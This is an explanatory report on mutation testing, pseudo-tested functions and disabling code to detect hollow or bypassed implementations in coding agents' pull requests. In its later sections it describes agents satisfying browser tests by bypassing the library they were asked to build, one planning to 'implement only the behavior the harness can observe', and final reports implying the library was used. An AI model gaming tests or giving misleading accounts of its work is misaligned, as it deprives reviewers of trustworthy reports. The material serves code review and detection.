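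Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, set out how the assumptions fit together. Take a program and all its close neighbours, meaning the programs that a competent programmer could have written by mistake in its place. Suppose that:

- either the program or one of its neighbours is correct;
- the program gives the right answer on every test;
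- every neighbour that behaves differently from the program gives a different answer on at least one test.

Suppose a program passes every test, and the tests distinguish it from every neighbour that behaves differently. If one of its neighbours is correct, then the program is correct too. The correct neighbour would give the same answer as the program on every test, so the two must behave identically.

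The logic is sound, but there are usually far too many neighbours to try. Mutants are a small sample of them, and the coupling effect, if it holds, would let that sample represent the rest.

Budd and colleagues proved that it does so for some very simple programs, including decision tables, which list rules for turning the answers to yes-or-no questions into actions. A table with 20 questions has over a million possible inputs. If it has ten rules, it has at most 400 mutants, and at most 400 tests are enough to kill all those that behave differently from the original. Under certain conditions, those tests also distinguish the table from every other table with the same questions and actions. One condition is that no two rules lead to the same actions. Budd and colleagues show that the result can fail without it by giving two tables that behave differently, yet agree on eight tests that kill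 all the mutants of one of them.

There is no such proof for ordinary software, and *Hints on Test Data Selection* presents the coupling effect as an empirical principle that nobody can hope to prove.

The competent programmer hypothesis looks doubtful for hollow implementations. A function that consists of `return 0` is many edits away from one that finds and deletes old sessions. Small changes to it produce functions like `return 1`, and a test that rules those out provides very little evidence about session deletion.

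### How closely mutants resemble real bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked the coupling effect against 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared test suites that differed only by one new or strengthened test, which exposed the fault. They ran the suites on mutants of the corrected code and counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if the suite that caught the fault also killed that mutant and the other suite missed it. A developer trying to kill that mutant beforehand would have had a fair chance of writing a test that caught the bug.

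By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand:

| Why no mutant matched the fault | Faults |
|---|---|
| The algorithm was wrong and needed changing or rewriting | 37 |
| An existing operator was too limited, for example because it never deletes a `return` | 25 |
| The code needed a new operator, such as one that drops a call which cleans up text | 7 |
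| The program contained extra code that had to go | 7 |
| The code called the wrong one of several related functions | 5 |
| The fault depended on its context | 4 |
| A calculation went wrong, for example through numbers too large to store | 4 |
| The code broke a rule that a library relies on | 3 |
| One specific value in the code was wrong | 3 |

Better tools could cover the 32 faults that need a stronger or new operator. For the other 63, about 18% of all the faults, Just and colleagues saw no obvious operator that would help. More than half of these are wrong algorithms, which most resemble the mistakes of an agent that has misunderstood the task.

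The study also measured what mutation testing adds to coverage. In 258 of the 480 comparisons, the test that exposed the fault ran no new code, so a coverage report would not have helped. The mutation score still rose in 153 of them (59%), but only slightly, because these tests killed an average of two additional mutants each. A serious gap in a test suite may therefore show up as one or two surviving mutants in a long list, with hardly any effect on the score.

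Later work supports using individual mutants more than it supports the mutation score. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) studied 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from C programs. When test suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and real fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Chen and colleagues' objection to fixed-size comparisons of coverage also applies here, because the number of tests and the score naturally rise together.

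Papadakis and colleagues also found that, for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults, the top tenth of suites by score did significantly better than random suites of the same size, with average improvements in fault detection of 11% and 46% respectively. They explain the weak correlations by noting that most faults had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total and the rest added noise to the score.

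Gay and Salahirad found a similar imbalance using a stricter criterion. They called a mutant strongly coupled to a real fault only if it made exactly the same tests fail, for the same reasons. About half of their 144 faults had at least one such mutant, but only 9.9% of the 32,002 mutants qualified, even though every mutant was in a line that developers had changed to fix the fault. A team therefore learns very little from comparing two suites that score 71% and 74%, and is more likely to learn something useful by reading the mutants that survived.

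In the largest study, Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed and ran mutation testing on the code before and after each fix. For 1,043 of them (70%), at least one mutant survived the old tests but not the tests that developers added with the fix. The old tests already covered the faulty changes, so measuring coverage would not have revealed the gap. In these cases, mutation testing would have pointed to a gap in the right place before the bug was introduced.

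The median fix for these bugs affected three files and about 46 lines, although some of those edits may have been unrelated to the bug. So the coupling effect seems to hold fairly often even when bugs are larger than a strict reading of the competent programmer hypothesis allows.

Even when a surviving mutant points to a gap in the tests, it can help prevent a bug only if a developer responds with a suitable test. Google's developers often respond to surviving mutants, which the company's system shows them during code review. The median number per change falls from one at the start of the review to zero by the end.

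Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the 459 bugs that no mutant matched. Stronger or additional operators might have caught 27 of them. For the other 23, they knew of no suitable operator, often because the mistake was in a configuration or in the specification itself. They conclude that mutation testing can help establish whether code implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the correct one.

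Among the mutants that did match a bug, most came from the simplest of Google's five operators, which deletes a block of statements.

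## Deleting functions and statements to find code that is run but not checked

Extreme mutation removes the entire body of a function and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they fail to detect that the function now does nothing. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) introduced the method with a small example. A Java class holds a number that starts at 0. One function adds to the number, and another reports whether it is even. The test adds 6 and asserts that the number is even. It still passes when the body of the adding function is removed, because the number stays at 0, which is also even.

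This test runs every line, and its assertion looks sensible. But it would also pass if the programmer had left the adding function empty, because the number would stay at 0, which is even. Adding 7 and asserting that the number is odd would have caught the empty function. Niedermayr and colleagues call a function pseudo-tested if the tests run it but would all still pass if its body were removed.

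### Replacing the body

The procedure is the same as for other mutants, except that the tool replaces the whole body of one covered function at a time.

The tool empties the body of a function that returns nothing. In Java, a function that returns a value must still return something of the right type or the program won't build, so the tool tries two fixed values in turn. Niedermayr and colleagues used false and true for yes-or-no answers, 0 and 1 for whole numbers, and an empty string and "A" for text. Their main experiment left out functions that return more complicated objects. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) included them by returning `null`, Java's counterpart to Python's `None`.

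Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, distinguish four outcomes. For a function that returns a whole number, they work out as follows:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Not covered | No test runs the function |
| Required | At least one test fails with `return 0`, and at least one with `return 1` |
| Partially tested | A test fails with one of the values, but every test passes with the other |
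| Pseudo-tested | Every test passes with both values |

Studies differ in how they count partially tested functions. Niedermayr et al. and Vera-Pérez et al. treat a function as tested if at least one replacement makes a test fail, while Maton et al. count partially tested functions as pseudo-tested.

### Why one return value is not enough

For the two sessions in the agent's test, one old and one recent, the session function should return 1. The outcome depends on what the test asserts:

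| Assertions | With `return 0` | With `return 1` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not `None` | Passes | Passes | Pseudo-tested |
| The result is 1 | Fails | Passes | Partially tested |
| The result is 1 and only the recent session remains | Fails | Fails | Required |

The middle row shows why the tool needs two values. If it tried only `return 1`, it would report that no test checks the function, even though the assertion checks the count. If it tried only `return 0`, it would report the function as required, and the developer wouldn't learn that a version that deletes nothing and always returns 1 would pass. The replacement happened to match the expected value in an example from the coding-agent benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), where an agent's test asserted that a function returned 0 and so still passed when the function's whole body became `return 0`.

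Even when a function's body is replaced with two different return values in turn, a single assertion about one of its effects can be enough for the function to count as required. The improved session test in the previous section had four sessions and expected the function to delete two of them. If that test asserted only that the result is 2, both `return 0` and `return 1` would make it fail, and the function would count as required even though nothing checks whether any session was deleted. Vera-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of values could change a function's label.

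### How common pseudo-tested functions are

Niedermayr and colleagues examined 14 open-source Java projects. Depending on the project, between 1.9% and 71.4% of the covered functions they could mutate were pseudo-tested, and most projects fell between 6% and 53%. The highest figure comes from a small sample, in which 35 of about 49 functions were pseudo-tested.

An average of 11.4% of functions were pseudo-tested in the six projects studied with unit tests, compared with 35.5% in the eight where the researchers used only system tests. A system test runs the complete program and compares its end result, such as a report, with the expected one. It runs many functions, but the result may reflect what only some of them did. The full suites in those eight projects may check more than the 35.5% suggests, because the researchers ignored any unit tests there. Still, a pull request whose only new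 test runs the application from end to end deserves some suspicion, even if its diff coverage is good.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues repeated the study on 21 Java projects using Descartes, a plug-in they had built for PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java. They found pseudo-tested functions in every project, and the share ranged from 1% to 46%. Overall, 2,540 of the 28,808 functions they analysed (9%) were pseudo-tested, and in two-thirds of the projects the share was about 7% or less.

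The 46% is for SCIFIO, a library for scientific image formats. Of its 72 pseudo-tested functions, 62 were in a single class that adds descriptive data to medical images, a feature the tests never checked. One neglected feature can therefore account for most of a project's percentage.

Projects with lower coverage tended to have a larger share of pseudo-tested functions (a correlation of −0.67). AuthzForce, an access-control project, was an exception. Its tests reached only 47% of its functions, but just 4% of those analysed were pseudo-tested, because the tests were thorough. By contrast, Increment's *Testing beyond coverage* (2021) describes `ensureCapacity`, a function in the Commons Collections library. More than 900 tests run it, calling it over 11,000 times, and none fails when its body is removed. The function makes room for more data in a lookup table, which affects the program's performance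 but not its results.

These were all open-source projects, but commercial code may not be very different. In *Extreme mutation testing in practice*, Betka and Wagner (2021) studied a program from the semiconductor industry with more than 11,000 unit tests and found that 291 of its 2,041 functions (14%) were pseudo-tested. Counting those functions as uncovered would have lowered line coverage from 89% to 82%.

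Betka and Wagner looked at 25 of these functions more closely. Eight had tests with no assertions, and three had good tests that missed one property, such as the header of a table whose rows they did check. The other 14 did jobs like logging that the tests ran only in passing. Lead developers who reviewed 101 such functions for Vera-Pérez and colleagues thought only 30 were worth the effort of writing a better test.

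Because code written by people has pseudo-tested functions at these rates, finding a few in an agent's pull request is not evidence that the agent cut corners. Any of them could still be hollow without a test failing, and the reviewer can read just that handful to check, which is much less work than reading the whole change.

### Where ordinary mutants give a better impression

Extreme mutation makes far fewer mutants than ordinary mutation testing, so it usually finishes much sooner. *Descartes* (Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry, 2018) gives the example of a function that decides whether a character is allowed in an XML file. Two mutants, one that always returned true and one that always returned false, were enough to show that the tests didn't check the function's answer. PIT's ordinary operators produced 45 mutants of the same function.

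Deleting a function's body can also find gaps that ordinary mutants miss. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, PIT made 69 small changes to a function called `load`, and the tests killed all 69. Yet when Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues deleted the entire body, no test failed. Each small change had made the program crash, while the empty function caused no visible error. Across the 21 projects, 63 pseudo-tested functions had a perfect mutation score, although 34 of them had only one or two mutants. A hollow implementation is more like the empty body than the crashing mutants, because it usually runs without errors.

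But extreme mutation is coarse. In a date library, the tests killed every mutant that replaced the whole body of a subtraction function, but missed an ordinary mutant that changed the function's check for the smallest number the computer can store. Deleting a function's body shows only whether the tests depend on it at all, so smaller mutants are still needed to find out how carefully the tests check it.

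### Tests that pass without the function

Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues also traced several pseudo-tested functions back to their tests and proposed fixes. Some of these tests would look fine to a reviewer skimming a pull request.

Commons IO has a class that writes the same data to two destinations. Its test wrote some data and asserted that both destinations had the same contents. When the writing function was emptied, neither destination received anything, so their contents still matched and the test still passed. Comparing each destination with the expected data fixed the test.

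In the Java toolkit for Amazon Web Services, the assertion was inside a mock network connection. The function under test was supposed to pass the mock a list of security protocols, which the assertion would check. An emptied function never called the mock, so the assertion never ran. The researchers made the mock record the list instead and moved the assertion to the end of the test, so that it runs regardless of what the function does.

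A test in Commons Codec passed pairs of names to a function that determines whether they sound alike, but had no assertion to check the results. When the researchers added one, it failed on the first pair because the names in the test were wrong. Nobody had noticed because the test would have passed with any names. The projects' developers accepted all three repairs.

### Deleting one statement at a time

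A function can be required even if the tests check only half of what it does. The four-session test asserts only that the result is 2, so it fails when the function's whole body is replaced but still passes when only the line `sessions.remove(session)` is deleted.

Maton and colleagues therefore applied the same idea to single statements. Rebuilding a Java program for each deletion would be slow, and some versions wouldn't build at all. If the tool deleted the line that creates a variable, for example, later lines would refer to something that doesn't exist. Their tool, PseudoSweep, gets around both problems by putting every statement behind a switch. In Python, the loop of the session function would look roughly like this:

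```python
for session in list(sessions):
    if now - session.last_seen > timedelta(days=30):
        if enabled(4):
            sessions.remove(session)
        if enabled(5):
            removed += 1
```

Normally `enabled` returns true for every number, and the program behaves as before. To delete statement 4, the tool makes `enabled(4)` return false and reruns the tests. One build thus contains every possible deletion. (The real tool also puts switches around the larger statements, including the loop itself, and around whole functions.)

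When a statement creates a variable, PseudoSweep first gives the variable a default value and puts only the real assignment behind the switch. This lets the program still build, but sometimes the default equals the real value. If the default is 0, for example, "deleting" `removed = 0` would change nothing, and the tests would rightly pass.

The study covered 27 Java projects, four of them well-known Apache libraries and the other 23 chosen at random from a large public repository. Tests ran 50,178 statements, and 722 of them (about 1.4%) were pseudo-tested. Of these, 350 (48%) were in functions that whole-body deletion had classified as required, so a developer who deleted only whole functions would have had no reason to look at those statements.

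Two of the Apache libraries account for 244 of the 350 statements and 14 of the projects had none, so the 48% may not generalize. Seven small projects had no pseudo-tested functions either, so the earlier finding that every project has some doesn't hold for all software.

One function turns text into a code through a long series of replacements. Tests ran the function and depended on its result, but 23 of its 63 statements could each be deleted without making a test fail. The same tests would have passed if an agent had written the function and left out one of those statements. PIT's default operators made only three mutants in the whole function, and the tests killed two of them.

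Maton and colleagues manually inspected 119 pseudo-tested statements from required functions. They excluded 27, mostly because the statement did something like logging or the tool had misclassified it. Of the other 92 statements, 70 had no assertion aimed at them, nine had no test designed for them, and seven had an assertion that checked only part of the output. The last six were covered by tests that expected an exception (an error signal) but accepted one from the wrong place.

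### The exception test that passes without an exception

A different fault in an exception test provides the paper's main example. A function in Commons Codec decodes text from web addresses and should raise a particular exception if the text is invalid. Translated into Python, the test has this structure:

```python
def test_invalid_text():
    try:
        decode(invalid_text)
    except Exception as error:
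        assert isinstance(error, DecoderError)
```

The test calls the function with invalid text. If the function raises an exception, the assertion in the `except` block checks that it is the right type. If no exception occurs, Python skips that block and the test passes without running any assertion.

PseudoSweep could therefore delete the statement that raises the exception without any test failing. Coverage doesn't reveal the problem, because the test does run that statement in the original function. Deleting the whole body doesn't reveal it either, because another test that checks a different behaviour of the same function then fails. The fix is to add a line directly after the call to `decode` that fails the test if execution reaches it.

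Ordinary mutation testing would probably have missed this too. The 27 projects contained 1,997 statements that raise exceptions, and PIT's default operators produced only 82 mutants in them. Dipongkor and colleagues found that error handling is among the code that agents' pull requests test least, so a tool that can delete these statements is particularly useful for checking that code.

### When the delivered function is already hollow

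If the agent's original function contained only `return 0`, replacing its body with `return 0` changes nothing, so every test that passed before still passes, however strict it is. Tool makers have good reason to filter out such pointless mutants, but the filter can also remove the hollow function from the report.

By default, Descartes skips several kinds of functions that are usually uninteresting, including functions with no instructions and functions that only return a literal constant, such as 0, according to STAMP's *Running Descartes on your project*, the documentation from the project that develops the tool. A Java version of the hollow session function would get no mutants, not even `return 1`, so it would never appear among the pseudo-tested functions. The setting `-STOP_METHODS()` switches off all these exclusions, while `+STOP_METHODS(except[empty] except[constant])` switches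 off only those for empty functions and functions that return a constant.

The research has the same gap. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues left out both kinds of functions, and Niedermayr and colleagues left out those without statements. Their percentages describe unchecked functions that contain real code, so they don't measure how often programmers deliver empty ones.

PIT's own default operators also create no mutants for a function that consists only of `return 0`. One of them replaces a returned number with 0, but according to PIT's documentation, the tool drops this mutant if the function already returns a fixed 0. None of the other default operators applies to such a function.

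By contrast, the source code of the Rust tool cargo-mutants (version 27.0.0) shows that it skips functions with empty bodies, but for other functions it drops a replacement only if it is identical to the existing body. The guide *Generating mutants* lists 0, 1 and −1 as the replacements for ordinary whole numbers, so a function whose body is just `0` gets two mutants, 1 and −1. Both would survive a test as weak as the agent's, and the tool would report them.

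A test that expects the hollow function's output would hide the problem again. Suppose the list contains only a recent session and the test asserts that the result is 0. The test passes on the hollow function and fails on the mutants that return 1 and −1. The tool would then report that the tests caught every mutant, even though the function does nothing.

A reviewer can cover part of this gap by comparing the functions that a pull request adds with those the tool mutated. In cargo-mutants, `--list` prints the mutants without running any tests. A new function with no mutants may be fine, but someone should read it.

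It's even simpler to search the added code for empty bodies, fixed return values and comments about missing logic. *Decalage* (2026) found that small language models left more than a quarter of the functions they generated as stubs, or hollow placeholders. Most of these had empty bodies, and some contained phrases like "in a real implementation" where the logic should have been. Because the models were small and worked from written requirements, the rate is weak evidence about current coding agents, but the phrases are still worth searching for.

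Static checkers, which examine code without running it, can automate part of the search. SonarSource, which makes the checker SonarQube, has a Java rule called *Methods should not return constants* that reports functions (methods, in Java) whose only statement returns a constant. A related rule, *Methods returns should not be invariant*, covers functions with several return statements that all return the same value.

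SonarSource wrote the first rule to make code clearer, and it recommends declaring a constant instead of a function. That is the wrong fix for a hollow implementation, because an agent told only to clear the warning could declare the constant without writing the missing code.

Developers can also easily evade the rule by accident. The bug report *False negative java:S3400* describes a function that puts a fixed string into a one-item list and immediately takes it out. The function always returns the same string, but SonarQube doesn't report it. Descartes should still mutate such a function, because its body is more than a literal constant. If no test checks the returned string, replacing the body will reveal that, and a reviewer who then reads the function will see that it does nothing useful.

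## Disabling delivered code to see whether the product depends on it

Even a well-tested function is hollow if nothing in the product uses it. To find such code, a reviewer can disable one delivered part and run acceptance tests, which check the finished product from the outside. If the product depends on that part, at least one test should fail.

The edit is the same as in extreme mutation. Here, though, if the tests still pass, the reviewer doubts the code instead of the tests, because the tests come from someone other than the agent and the reviewer has reason to trust them.

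Suppose the agent delivers a correct `delete_stale_sessions`, with the pinning rule and thorough unit tests, together with a job that the website runs every night:

```python
def nightly_cleanup(sessions, now):
    for session in list(sessions):
        old = now - session.last_seen > timedelta(days=30)
        if old and not session.pinned:
            sessions.remove(session)
```

The job contains its own copy of the loop and never calls `delete_stale_sessions`. An acceptance test runs the job and checks that the old session is gone and the pinned one remains. The test passes both before and after the reviewer replaces the function's body with `return 0`. The function's own unit tests now fail, but they would fail whether or not the website uses the function.

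### What it can mean when nothing breaks

Another possible explanation is that the part is dead, meaning that nothing in the product calls it and nothing does its job. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, gave coding agents 43 real development tasks from enterprise code bases and scored the results against 750 separate requirements. The best agent delivered only six tasks in full. Unfinished code and missing connections, such as an event handler that the agent wrote but never registered, accounted for 72.0% of the lost credit.

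Or the part may be redundant, so that the product runs it but something else would produce the same result without it. If the cleanup job skips pinned sessions and the database also refuses to delete them, a reviewer can remove either safeguard without visible effect, but removing both would let the job delete pinned sessions.

Finally, the acceptance tests may not check what the part does. If none of them includes a pinned session, they will all pass with the pinning rule removed from the nightly job, even though real users rely on that rule.

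Recording coverage during the acceptance tests helps to tell these cases apart:

| Explanation | Do the acceptance tests run the part? | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | No | Search the product for callers and find none |
| Bypassed by a copy | No | Disable the copy and see a test fail |
| Redundant | Usually | Disable the part and its backup together and see a test fail |
| Untested | Sometimes | Write a test for the behaviour, disable the part again and see the test fail |

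### Two agents rebuild a data table

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found many bypassed parts in a controlled experiment. They asked coding agents to take a table component from Microsoft's Fluent UI, written for the React web framework, and rebuild it for Angular, another web framework. The instructions called for a library of parts that other developers could reuse and explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo. The agents could read the original code, so they didn't have to guess how the table should behave.

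A library displays nothing by itself, so testing it in a browser requires a demo application. The researchers had 222 browser tests, each checking one behaviour of such a demo. The original React table passes them all. They ran GitHub's Copilot CLI three times with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5 under each of three conditions, for 18 runs.

In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions in one of those two conditions called the tests a development aid and not the goal, while the instructions in the other left out that warning.

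Without access, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. Each passed between 148 and 189 tests, so 33 to 74 behaviours were missing or wrong. The agents had checked their work with their own unit tests, which didn't cover most of the interactive behaviour. Only one agent considered testing in a browser, and it decided that its unit tests were enough.

Those scores are a little uncertain because the researchers had to write a demo for each library, as the agents hadn't built one that the browser tests could use. One of these demos originally supplied some navigation behaviour that the library lacked. Removing that behaviour from the demo lowered the run's score from 170 to 148.

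With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, the GPT-5.5 agent looked at the test tool's help page but never ran the tests, and its library scored 161. Judged by scores alone, giving agents access appears to have been almost completely successful.

### Used, bypassed and missing parts

Ma and colleagues then examined whether the demos used the libraries. They looked at four parts that have to keep track of something: which rows the user has selected, how the table is sorted, how wide each column is, and where keyboard navigation has got to. Each part received one of three verdicts:

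| Verdict | Label in the paper | What the code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Used | ND | The demo calls the library's version |
| Bypassed | L2 | The library has a working-looking version, but the demo has its own and never calls the library's |
| Missing | L1 | The library has no version, or only the visible elements, and the behaviour exists only in the demo |

A script checked the verdicts by counting places where the demo imports or calls the relevant library code. It ignored imports that only supply the name of a data type, because these don't run anything.

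The two conditions with test access produced 12 runs and therefore 48 verdicts:

| Agent and instructions | Scores out of 222 | Used | Bypassed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, with the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

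The four "used" verdicts for the GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 mean little because the agent built no demo that could have bypassed its library. In each of the other five GPT-5.5 runs, at least three of the four parts were bypassed or missing. Claude did much better, with problems in two of its six runs.

A score of 222 was therefore possible whether the demo relied on the library throughout or almost entirely ignored it. The agents satisfied the tests by putting the tested behaviour directly into the demo, where nobody else can reuse it.

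### Disabling the bypassed parts

The script's verdicts are based on reading code, so Ma and colleagues checked them by experiment. To check a part, they turned the library method that does its work into a no-op, kept the method's name and inputs so that everything still compiled, and reran the part's tests.

The clearest comparison involves column resizing in two runs that both scored 222. In one of Claude's libraries, the `setColumnWidth` method calculates and stores a column's new width. Making it return immediately caused 12 of the 29 resize tests to fail. The other 17 presumably check things like the appearance of the resize handle. One of GPT-5.5's libraries had a similar method, but the demo calculated widths in a function of its own, so all 29 tests still passed when the library's method was disabled.

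The Claude result shows that the tests check resizing, since the same 29 tests caught a broken version. An experiment on the GPT-5.5 library alone couldn't have distinguished a bypassed part from an untested one.

The researchers repeated the experiment on all 12 bypassed parts, and replacing any of them with a no-op made no test fail. They also disabled keyboard navigation in two libraries whose demos used it. Of the 34 navigation tests, 15 failed for one library and 7 for the other.

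Selection and sorting, which make up nine of the 12 bypassed parts, had no such control. For those, the case depends more on the code, where the demo contains its own version and never calls the library's. That is strong evidence, and the tests probably don't ignore sorting, since they have names like "click each column sorts it ascending".

The experiment can't detect a missing part, because there is nothing to disable. Eight of the 20 problems were missing parts, and only examining the code revealed them. The experiment also doesn't show that a bypassed part is faulty. GPT-5.5's resizing code might work perfectly if another developer imported it, but the tests never ran it, so the score of 222 isn't evidence of whether it works.

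### What the agents said they had delivered

The agents didn't mention any of this in their final messages. One GPT-5.5 agent listed services for selection, sorting and sizing among what it had added, and reported 222 passing tests. Both statements were true, but together they would naturally lead a reader to assume that the demo used the three services, when it used none of them.

Another GPT-5.5 agent said it had implemented the component library, but the library contained the table's visible elements and no code for selecting, sorting or resizing. Earlier in the run, the agent had written that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". A third agent described standalone table elements with sorting, selection and resizing, but it delivered only a 1,758-line application file and no library.

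### How far the result generalizes

The study covers one task, two models and a single agent product, with three runs per condition. The four parts of the library aren't independent, since an agent that puts sorting in the demo will probably put selection there too. Ma and colleagues present the study as evidence that this failure occurs and leave open how common it is. The difference between the two versions of the instructions is hard to interpret because the researchers changed several things at once.

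The task may have made this failure unusually easy, because the agents had to build both a library and a demo, and only the demo could pass a test. An ordinary web application often has only one place to put the behaviour.

Still, coding agents often write new copies of code that already exists. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 series of five related requests in established Python projects. After the first request, 13.8% of the series contained a function that largely repeated an existing one, and after the fifth, 50.8% did. The proportion of tests passed barely changed. In real pull requests, *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found an average redundancy score of 0.29 for agents' code and 0.15 for people's.

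### Reverting an agent's patch block by block

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) applied a related method to 7,660 patches (sets of code changes) by 18 models. Every patch had already passed its task's tests. 6,728 patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, and 932 were for DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages.

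The researchers divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They restored the original code in one block, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task's tests. The block was needed if a test failed and unneeded otherwise.

They illustrate this with a function that should return `None` for an empty date but raises an error instead. An imaginary agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, an input type check, a renamed variable and a debugging message. The test fails only when the fix is reverted, so one block in four is needed.

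Agents pad their code no more than developers do, as measured by the share of unneeded code blocks in their patches. Goel and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the patches the projects' developers had written for the same tasks. On DeepSWE, the average was about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

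The averages look low partly because many patches, including half of the developers' SWE-bench Verified patches, have only one code block. That block always counts as needed because the task is unsolved without it. Among patches with at least two blocks, an average of about 25% of the agents' blocks and 27% of the developers' were unneeded.

### How many "unneeded" blocks are really unneeded

When all the developers' blocks are pooled instead of averaged by patch, 434 of 1,317 (33%) were not needed to pass the task tests. Accepted fixes are unlikely to contain that much useless code, so the tests probably don't check everything the fixes do.

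Goel and colleagues therefore built a stricter check, in which a language model wrote short scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. The researchers ran these scripts on three versions of the program: one with the agent's full patch, one with that patch minus the block, and one with the developer's patch. The block counted as needed after all if removing it changed the program's behaviour and the developer's version behaved like the one with the full patch.

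They report that with this check, only 3% of the developers' blocks remained unneeded, down from 33%. These two percentages seem to be counted differently. The paper's raw numbers leave 71 of the 1,317 blocks unneeded, or 5%, while 3% matches the average per patch, which fell from 14%. By either count, most of the blocks that the task tests had flagged as unneeded were actually needed.

For the agents' blocks, the scripts gave a more varied picture. They covered 3,559 blocks that the task tests had called unneeded:

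| Effect of removing the block | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No script detected a change | 408 | 11% |
| Behaviour changed, and the developer's version matched the full patch | 1,263 | 35% |
| Behaviour changed, and the developer's version matched the patch without the block | 1,586 | 45% |
| Behaviour changed, with a mixed match or none | 302 | 8% |

Only about one in nine of these blocks appeared to do nothing. Around a third did something that the developer's fix also does but the tests don't check. The largest group changed the program's behaviour in a way that the developer's fix did not. A reviewer should read that code with particular care, because the change may be one that nobody asked for and no task test covers it.

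The stricter check also reverses the comparison with developers. Agents' average share of needed code is 2.3 percentage points higher than developers' with the task tests alone, but 4.5 points lower with the stricter check. However, the stricter check favours developers, because an agent's block counts as needed only if it matches the developer's behaviour, and a developer's block automatically matches its own patch. When any change in behaviour counts as a need for both groups, agents' average share is 0.8 points higher. The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents or developers leave more unneeded code.

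### Removing unneeded blocks automatically

A team that has just received an agent's patch usually has no hidden task tests to run. Goel and colleagues tried several ways of cleaning up SWE-bench Verified patches without those tests and judged the results with the stricter check. Precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of all unneeded blocks that the method removed.

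| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches that still solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to justify each block and drop the rest | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Remove a block if the agent's own tests still pass | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Also require the project's existing tests to pass | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Even with both sets of tests, more than half of the blocks the method deleted were needed (about 460 of 863), and it broke roughly one patch in nine. Most of the wrongly removed code implemented behaviour that neither set of tests exercised. With the existing tests alone, precision on the same patches was lower, at 22.0%, because those tests predate the new behaviour.

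Tests like these can list blocks for someone to review, but they are not a safe basis for deleting code. The removal method also worked on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, mostly because the agent's work contained no test command that the researchers could run separately.

### What each method can reveal about hollow code

Both studies switch code off and rerun tests, but their methods give different results for hollow code. If `delete_stale_sessions` consists only of `return 0` and the nightly job calls it, reverting the block that adds the function also removes its name. The job then crashes, a test fails and the block counts as needed. Replacing the body with a no-op keeps the name, so nothing changes and the function shows up as inert. A no-op is therefore the better test of whether a function does any work.

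Good acceptance tests should fail when the product relies on an empty function, even before anyone disables code. Disabling code is most useful when the product works but it is unclear which code makes it work.

The Angular study also started from a list of parts that the instructions had asked for, so if the demo doesn't use the library's sorting, the delivery is faulty. Block reversal needs no such list, which made it practical for thousands of patches, but an unneeded block might be anything from a dead feature to a harmless extra check. It can also miss that two blocks back each other up, because each looks unneeded until someone removes both.

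### Why the outside tests matter so much

A test that fails after a reviewer disables some code is good evidence that the product runs that code, but a suite that still passes is much weaker evidence that the product doesn't need it. Research on debloating, which tries to shrink programs by removing features that a particular user doesn't need, shows how misleading a passing suite can be.

In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) identified by hand the code that 11 programs needed for selected features, then compared it with what eight automatic debloating tools kept. Two of the tools, Blade and Chisel, try deletions and use tests to check which are safe. On average, Blade removed 71% of the lines that should have stayed and Chisel removed 73%. In one program, Blade removed 94%.

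Much of the lost code handled situations that tests rarely create. Blade deleted the locks that stop parallel parts of a sorting program from corrupting shared data, and this corruption may appear only under heavy load. Another tool, Cov, removed an error message that the folder-creation command `mkdir` prints when the operating system refuses the request. Bilal and colleagues point out that more tests of the usual kind wouldn't trigger this message, because it requires something like a disk fault.

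It also matters whether the agent could run the tests while it worked. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents visible tests of individual features and withheld tests that combined those features. Leading agents passed virtually all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. Tests that an agent has worked to pass can still show which code the product uses, as they did for the Angular tables, but they are less reliable for judging whether the product is complete.

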